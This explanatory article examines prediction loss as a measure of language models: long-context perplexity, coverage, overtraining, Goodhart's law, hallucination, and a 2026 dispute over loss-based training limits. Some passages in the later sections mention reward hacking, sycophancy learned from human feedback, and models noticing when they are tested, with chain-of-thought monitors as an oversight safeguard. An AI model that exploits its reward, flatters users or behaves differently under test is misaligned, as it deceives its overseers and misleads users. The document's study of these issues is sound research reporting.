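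The researchers looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. They asked it to copy rows of zeros, some of which ended in a 1 (00…00 and 00…01). As the rows got longer, the model usually still gave the zeros a high probability, but the probability it gave to the final 1 collapsed. Meanwhile, the losses on the two kinds of row grew closer. The results were noisy, partly because the model is bad at counting and sometimes predicted the end of the row too early. Long rows of identical digits are rare in ordinary text, so this is another unusual task, though a single wrong digit in a long table of payments could matter a lot.

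Averaging also causes problems with ordinary documents. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' perplexity on long government reports with their scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, and found almost no correlation.

To find out why, Fang and colleagues used a test called LongEval, in which a model must retrieve a number from one line of a long document. A typical answer starts by repeating words from the question, which a model can predict without looking at the document. Only the number depends on finding the right line. They tested two models on prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the tokens of the number was closely related to accuracy, but perplexity on the other tokens was not.

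Nobody has marked the important tokens in ordinary text, so the researchers used a reference model to find them. For each token, they compared the reference model's prediction from all the preceding text with its prediction from only a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens:

gain = ln q(token | full context) − ln q(token | short context)

A gain of more than 2 means the full context makes the token over seven times as probable. Fewer than 10 percent of the tokens in the government reports had a gain that large. Fang and colleagues also left out tokens that the reference model found hard to predict even with the full context. They call the perplexity on the remaining "key tokens" LongPPL, and its correlation with LongBench scores was as strong as −0.96. When they gave key tokens more weight in further training, accuracy on LongEval improved by up to 22 percent, which suggests these tokens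 matter for the ability to use long contexts.

LongPPL, like the weighted loss that Ge and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, recovers information that the ordinary average obscures, but it doesn't require benchmark scores. However, it leaves out tokens that only a stronger model than the reference model could predict, so it may miss the most advanced inferences.

Averaging over so few tokens can also make the score unstable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores were occasionally extremely large. For short texts, the ordinary average may be the better choice. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing out the steps of a solution. With Gemma-3 4B, ordinary perplexity was a better guide to which ones worked (rank correlation of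 0.82) than two versions of LongPPL (0.60 and 0.62).

### Good answers that a model hardly ever gives

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training can't reward an answer the model never writes. The same limit applies to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checking program keeps the best one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that how useful a base model is for both methods depends on its coverage, meaning whether it gives good answers enough probability to turn up in a reasonable number of tries.

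They define the coverage profile at N as the share of cases in which

p(answer | question) / q(answer | question) ≥ N

where p is the answer's probability in the training data and q is the model's probability. The cases are questions and answers drawn from the data. The name is slightly confusing, because the profile counts the answers that the model fails to cover, so a lower number is better. Suppose a certain proof makes up 10 percent of the answers to a question in the data, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 percent. The ratio is 100. The model therefore fails to cover the proof at N = 10 but covers it at N = 1,000. It has a 1 percent chance of writing the proof at least once in 10 tries and a 63 percent chance in 1,000.

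Prediction loss depends on the average logarithm of this ratio, while coverage depends on how often the ratio is very large. Two imaginary models show why these measures can give conflicting results. Each problem has one correct answer, and only that answer appears in the data. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 5 percent on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 100 percent on nine problems out of ten, but only about two in a billion on the tenth.

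| Model | Average loss per answer, in nats | Solved in one try | Solved within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5% | 99.4% |
| B | 2.0 | 90% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But reinforcement learning could improve model A on every problem, because model A sometimes gets each one right. Model B would almost never answer the remaining tenth correctly, so it would have nothing to learn from on those problems.

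A sufficiently low loss does guarantee good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that

coverage profile at N ≤ (extra loss over the whole answer) / (ln N − 1)

for N greater than e, where the extra loss is the model's distance from the floor. The difficulty is that the extra loss adds up over the tokens of an answer. A model that is only 0.01 nats per token above the floor is 10 nats above it on an answer of 1,000 tokens. For the formula to guarantee that the model fails to cover at most 10 percent of such answers, N would have to be around 10^44.

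Coverage can be far better than this guarantee. Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 cases and never appears in the 1,000 training examples. A model that gives it a probability of zero has an infinite expected loss, but leaves only one case in 10,000 uncovered.

The paper's main theorem is good news for next-token prediction. It shows that the model that best fits the training data tends to have good coverage, and that coverage can improve with more data even when the loss over whole answers remains large. Because the loss is logarithmic, every training answer that a model makes N times too unlikely adds at least ln N to its loss, compared with a model that has the true probabilities. A model with many such answers therefore can't have the lowest training loss. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights would reproduce the data's probabilities exactly, which is doubtful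 for real text.

To study what happens when a model can't fit its data perfectly, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find routes through networks of numbered points. Each network had a starting point, eight layers of four points and a destination. Most of the points were dead ends. The model was given a list of connections and had to write out a route. Every network had four possible routes, but the example routes followed a further rule that depended on the whole network. The networks came in two classes, one more common in the data, and the model couldn't learn both perfectly.

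The model's extra loss fell throughout training. Its coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model improved on the common class at the expense of the rarer one. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore not the one most likely to find a correct route when given many tries. When the model had only a few tries, loss predicted success about as well as coverage did.

The researchers designed the data to create this conflict, so the experiment can't show how often such conflicts occur in real pretraining. They cite a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning, which found that the rate of success within N tries can fall even as the loss improves.

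Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown. As a substitute, Chen and colleagues hold a tournament between checkpoints. For each pair, they count the held-out answers to which one checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability as the other. They choose the checkpoint whose worst result against any other checkpoint is best. In the route-finding experiment, this method selected better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing by loss did. The tournament uses the same probabilities as the loss, but compares them answer by answer instead of averaging them.

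### How well a model responds to further training

Base models also differ in how much they gain and lose from fine-tuning. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, affects both. Each training step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the weight decay coefficient λ times the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers often set λ to 0.1 by default.

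*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* uses "plasticity" to mean a model's capacity to learn new tasks. In one experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, varying only the amount of weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of worked reasoning problems, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

| Weight decay | Loss of the base model | Perplexity | Place after fine-tuning |
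|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 13.6 | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 13.7 | 1st |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 15.0 | 2nd |

The base model with the lowest loss came last of these three after fine-tuning. Even the model with a weight decay of 1.0, whose perplexity was 10 percent higher, did better. Because only weight decay varied, it must have caused the difference, though it is less clear how. Linear probes predicted the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from models with more weight decay, and the researchers suggest that these models may have held information in a form that was easier to use in fine-tuning.

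Models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, and the exceptions came from small groups of models, such as the four in the table. For the largest models, with 4 billion parameters, the researchers tried three values of weight decay, and the value that gave the lowest loss also gave the best results after fine-tuning. They accept that for very large models with long training runs, a lower loss might matter more than plasticity.

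Longer pretraining can also lower a base model's loss but make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint performed about as well as one trained on half as much text. The paper calls this "catastrophic overtraining", which overstates a drop of 2 or 3 percent.

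"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" suggests that longer training makes a network more sensitive to changes in its weights. The researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of models with 15 million to 90 million parameters and measured how much the perplexity rose. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise harmed it. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more training helps. Later, the growing sensitivity can outweigh the improvement.

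Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) offer a different explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. According to Rofin and colleagues, this makes the network's predictions more sensitive to small changes in its weights, so fine-tuning destroys more of what it has learned. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting during fine-tuning increased at the same point.

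The timing is good evidence that the learning rate matters, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved it's the cause. It may not be the whole explanation either, since Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models and still found that those trained on more text were more sensitive. Both accounts support fine-tuning with a lower learning rate as a partial remedy. Rofin and colleagues found that when different learning rates led to the same loss on the fine-tuning data, the lower ones preserved more of the base model's abilities. But Springer and colleagues found that a rate low enough to prevent the damage may also keep the model from learning the new task well.

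Overtraining may be a minor problem for most models. OLMo-1B was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter. That is 150 times the 20 per parameter that an influential 2022 study recommended for making the best use of computing power. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, though it might appear with more tokens.

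The weight-decay and overtraining results come from ordinary tasks, unlike the results on parity, copying and route-finding. The effects are small compared with the general trend. Springer and colleagues measured an effect of 2 to 3 percent. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of 31 models, scores typically differed by a similar amount, 3.1 points, from the line relating loss to scores. An effect of that size could easily change which of two checkpoints a developer should choose, but it wouldn't put a weak model ahead of a much stronger one.

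*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a far larger effect, but its test scores could hardly have shown which model had benefited most from pretraining. The study compared 27 models with 16 million parameters each, whose perplexity on held-out text ranged from 89 to 384. After fine-tuning on GLUE, an older set of language tasks, they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1, and the correlation between perplexity and score was only −0.28. The model with a perplexity of 384 scored slightly higher than the one with 89. However, five networks with no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after fine-tuning, so pretraining made no visible difference to the GLUE scores at this size.

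## What goes wrong when prediction loss is the target

Pretraining lowers a network's prediction loss over weeks or months, and developers then use the loss to choose between designs, mixtures of training text and checkpoints. A measure optimized this heavily can stop tracking what people wanted it to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about British monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. People now usually take Goodhart's law to mean that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

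### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Among the 31 public models discussed earlier, the correlation between loss and benchmark scores was −0.93. If both follow a bell curve, a model whose loss is two standard deviations better than average should have a benchmark score about 1.86 standard deviations better than average, which is only a slight shortfall. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, suggests that regressional Goodhart may just be the unavoidable error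 of an imperfect proxy and not what Goodhart's law is about.

The error can do more harm if it is sometimes extremely large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that bell-shaped errors produce only a very weak form of the law. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers, a higher score goes with a worse result on the goal. Leaked test text could cause such errors, because a model that had memorised the test would have an extremely low loss whatever its ability.

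In extremal Goodhart, optimizing a proxy moves a system into a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The OLMo-1B results fit this description, since longer pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned model worse while the base model kept improving.

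Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Loss and ability are correlated largely because they share causes, such as a bigger network and more training text. But a developer can also lower the loss without improving the model's ability. In the earlier yes-or-no example, raising the overconfident model's temperature lowered its loss without changing any of its answers.

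Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from those of the person who set the target. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. A network in pretraining is a poor candidate for this role, because it only predicts text and cannot choose the text or influence the people who wrote it. Its developers are a better candidate, since they might manipulate the loss to impress investors or to stay within an agreed limit.

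These mechanisms can lead to two different failures. A model may have a low loss on the test text but not predict new text well, or it may predict new text very well but not do what people want.

### A low score without good predictions

The simplest failure occurs when test text leaks into the training data. If a model with a loss of 2.6 nats per token had memorised 1 percent of the test text, its loss would fall by about 0.026. That is more than twice the gap between the two best base models in the weight-decay experiment, so a small leak could change which one a developer chose. As with benchmark contamination, a developer who tests every change on the same text can get a similar effect without a leak.

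A developer can also match the training mixture to the test. Suppose the test text is 80 percent code and 20 percent prose, while users want equal amounts of each. Model B trained on more code than model A.

| Model | Loss on code | Loss on prose | Loss on the test text | Loss on an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.580 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.560 | 0.725 |

Model B scores better on the test because it is better at predicting code, but it is worse at predicting what users want. It is a mistake to treat the test as a measure of prediction in general.

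Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark to measure perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, including posts from 100 leading Reddit communities, instead of assuming that a good result on one kind carries over to the others. Published figures often cover far fewer kinds of text. Cotra and Denain explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. A fixed set makes the models comparable, but training on more code in the same style could lower the loss without improving predictions of anything else.

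### Good predictions of false statements

Measuring loss separately for each kind of text would not prevent the other failure. Suppose that in a corpus, 70 percent of the answers to a question about cracking your knuckles repeat the misconception that it causes arthritis, and 30 percent correctly say that it doesn't. The table compares three models on held-out answers from the same writers.

| Model | Probability of the false answer | Average loss in nats |
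|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Nearly always truthful | 0.05 | 2.112 |

The truthful model has by far the highest loss. Training therefore favours the model that gives the falsehood a probability of 0.7, and so does anyone who picks a model by its loss. That model will be wrong seven times in ten if it samples its answers according to its probabilities, and every time if it always writes its most probable answer.

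A better predictor would also use the context. Suppose three-quarters of the answers come from web forums, where 90 percent are false, and a quarter from textbooks, where 10 percent are. Overall, 70 percent are still false. A model that distinguishes the two sources gives the false answer a probability of 0.9 in a forum and 0.1 in a textbook, which lowers its loss from 0.611 to 0.325. It has learned more about the subject and the people who write about it, yet it will more often mislead a user whose question reads like a forum post.

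Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer that is highly probable given the training text an "imitative falsehood". They contrast it with errors that come from learning too little, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 × 123 (the correct product is 152,643). Better prediction should make errors of this second kind rarer but imitative falsehoods more common. To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception or false belief.

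The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

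That example also shows a weakness in the comparison. The small model's answer counts as truthful even though it doesn't answer the question, and larger models gave more informative answers overall. The researchers also tested many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which lowered its score. But two other results support their explanation. Larger models did better on questions with the same form that involved no misconception, and model families that weren't used to choose the questions showed the same decline.

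These models are old, and post-training has since made models repeat common misconceptions less often. But it does so as Lin and colleagues recommended, by training the model towards something other than the most probable continuation of web text.

The most probable text may not be the best written. Veličković and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a method that searched for highly probable text produced worse writing than one that sampled from the more likely words, even though the sampled text was less probable. People don't always choose the most predictable word, so a model can predict their writing well and still write badly when it is used to find the most probable text.

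### Invented facts from an accurate corpus

Language models also hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods, including ones nobody had written before. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every statement in the corpus were true.

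Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the corpus and half come at random from the set E of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

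where |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that they have in the corpus.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes the model can make on the test. If a false statement passes, the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, and it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's writing error rate as to its test error rate. If a true statement fails, the model has given it too little probability. A calibrated model must give the statements below the 1/|E| threshold about as much total probability as they have in the corpus, and almost all of those statements are false.

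A birthday that never appears in the corpus illustrates the formula. A model with no information about it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The model correctly rejects the false dates but also rejects the true one, so its error rate on the test is one half. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives a lower bound of 99.7 percent on how often the model writes a wrong date. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

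A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict a corpus full of birthdays very badly. Minimising the loss pushes δ towards zero, because if the total probability of the statements above the threshold were too high or too low, rescaling it would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that an error-free base model would have to be badly calibrated.

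"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen. Suppose a corpus contains many statements about birthdays, and 20 percent are about a person whose birthday appears only once. If you removed one statement at random, there would be a 20 percent chance that the rest of the corpus didn't contain that birthday. So about 20 percent of further statements about birthdays should be new to the model, and it should get at least that share of birthdays wrong. The errors occur mainly on birthdays missing from the corpus, and the birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing.

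The exact theorem subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the corpus grows. For a calibrated model in the 20 percent example, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent with a million training statements and about 19 percent with a billion. It also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is true of birthdays but not of grammar or spelling. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear many times in the corpus.

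A perfect predictor of an accurate corpus would never invent a birthday, although training one might take an impossible amount of text. Perfect prediction would not remove misconceptions, however, because a perfect predictor of a corpus full of them would repeat them at exactly the rate at which people write them.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the benchmarks that developers use to compare models usually discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. Prediction loss doesn't have this fault, since it penalises overconfidence.

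*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that post-training makes their calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The paper's explanation is that developers optimise what they measure, and they generally don't measure calibration.

In a later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing is worthwhile only when

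chance of being right > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

They tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about the headline score would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

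With a stated penalty of zero, the remedy raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51. But in that condition the researchers had changed the remedy, asking the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score when only accuracy counts. The experiment also tested finished models rather than training any under the new rules, so it is still unknown how far better grading would reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

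### Objections to the statistical account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination is built into the transformer and that changing incentives cannot remove it. They say a transformer only continues patterns of words, must always produce something, and cannot detect when it has gone beyond the facts. They report that an external program prevented all false answers in their tests by checking answers and forcing the model to abstain when necessary.

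Their evidence shows that an external check can work, but not that it is the only thing that can. A model can also produce "I don't know" as a continuation, and the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more often when the stated penalty for a mistake was higher. The two sides also agree on more than the title suggests, because Kalai and colleagues expect base models to hallucinate and don't blame grading for that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

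A different objection is that models often give a wrong answer when the right one is available to them. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities just before a model began its answer. In one case the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a combined probability of about 50 percent to tokens that could begin one of the cathedral's names, but split this among "Saint", "St" and others. The most probable token, at 31 percent, began a different answer, and the model wrote that one.

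In nine post-trained models, 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers came after the model had given at least 20 percent probability to possible first tokens of the right answer. The share was higher in larger models, though they made fewer errors in total. These figures probably exaggerate how often the models knew the answer, because in about 80 percent of these cases the model wrote a correct first token and then went wrong, for example with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The high probability for "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" in the first place. The remaining cases, where the first token was also wrong, made up only 3 to 10 percent of all errors.

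Yeom and colleagues also found that in those cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with size in post-trained models but stayed at about 30 percent in base models. This is consistent with the claim that post-training makes models too confident, and it suggests that missing facts are only part of the explanation.

The theory also explains invented references poorly. Authors, publishers and libraries mention the same book or article in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that networks may be bad at storing bibliographic details. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues named both lack of ability and bad incentives as causes in their 2025 analysis but didn't separate the two experimentally.

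*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as anything that could appear in the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper can define errors as actual falsehoods only because it assumes that the training text contains none.

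### Why the loss is hard to cheat

Despite these problems, if people wrote the test text after training ended, a model can get a lower loss only by assigning better probabilities or by luck, and luck matters little over millions of tokens. Sounding sure, flattering the reader or writing at length doesn't help, because the text the model has to predict is already written.

This is a good reason to trust the loss as a measure of prediction, and Pachocki proposes using it to compare developers' models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also calls it an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The danger lies mostly in the choice of target. A model's probabilities can improve because it has a better grasp of medicine, or because it has become better at predicting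 medical myths, web page menus or one company's coding style. Each of these lowers the loss in proportion to how much it helps predict the chosen text. A developer can choose more accurate or more varied text, but the model is still trained to predict the answers in that text rather than to give true ones.

### Rewards for text the model writes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text that is scored, so it can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Developers often train a separate network, a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training a model to maximise that reward then produces longer answers that are no better, an effect called causal Goodhart. The paper leaves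 out adversarial Goodhart because models at the time were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, but it says later ones might.

Human judges have exploitable preferences too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people rating answers demonstrably prefer those that agree with them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic, so they adjust their confidence to match a user's beliefs instead of the evidence. Training a model to predict existing text doesn't reward sycophancy unless the people in the text behave that way themselves.

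It can be hard to tell whether a model has learned to exploit its reward or just lacks knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tries to separate the two by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model's ability is nearly the same in both, but an honest answer looks different. The base model's loss can't help settle the question because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Sycophancy learned during reinforcement learning can't improve that loss, and a developer who looks only at the loss won't detect it.

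## Prediction loss as a yardstick for frontier models

AI companies seldom publish the prediction losses of their strongest models, because competitors could use the figures to judge their progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 to one it had not yet released. Pachocki wrote that the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of informing competitors. He proposed that developers use loss to compare their models and to help decide when to stop and wait for safety research. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic responded by publishing its own losses and argued against relying on them.

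### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

OpenAI measured its models' losses on held-out code from its own codebase. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed later model. If these are nats per token, the models typically gave the actual next token probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Most of the improvement is recent. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

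David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to notice more often when they are being tested, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

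In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarises his reasons for choosing loss. Loss covers a broad range of abilities in one number, and models do not reach a maximum score on it as they do on benchmarks. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own. A falling loss might also warn them of abilities nobody has thought to test, but only vaguely, because nobody has been able to say which abilities appear at which loss.

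A common limit would also require a common way of measuring loss. Manheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that correcting for tokens was easy. Correcting for differences in text is harder because each company measures loss on its own data. A fair comparison would need text that none of them had trained on or could tune a model to.

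### The break in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the data. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, the plausible range is 4 to 10 times.

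The difference matters for any limit near 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a loss of 0.761. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate or nearly three years at the old one. The new rate comes from less than a year of models, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could have applied its backlog of improvements in a few larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If this explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up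 the backlog.

Anthropic's prediction losses give this some support. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, the loss of Anthropic's best released model fell from 0.250 to 0.237, or about 0.022 a year. The rate was about 0.043 a year if we include an unreleased model that reached 0.225. On these rough figures, Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4, far less than OpenAI's. If a general advance in AI research had caused all of OpenAI's acceleration, the two companies would probably have sped up by more similar amounts.

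The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary with longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would understate the progress before 2026. But the change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall that started two years later.

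Ord also objects that recent models were trained with more emphasis on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that losses on mixtures of code, web text and other material were strongly correlated across 19 open models. This correlation weakens Ord's objection, though it doesn't show how much OpenAI changed its training mixture.

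Measures of what finished models can do showed no comparable break. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers proposed a possible reason on 5 December, which is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Prediction loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a benchmark question. If the newer models predict each token better but gain less from writing more of them, their loss could fall sharply while their ECI scores stayed on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

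### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan responded on 4 December. He thanked Pachocki for sharing data that companies rarely publish, and agreed that AI must not start to improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, developers can raise it artificially, and limiting it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

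The evidence for the first drawback includes OpenAI's prediction losses. The table lists these and Anthropic's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss on the developer's own test text | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
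| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The Claude losses are lower because Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's. The scores are only roughly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

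From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141, about 70 times as much. The gain in score for a given drop in loss therefore varies between models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149.

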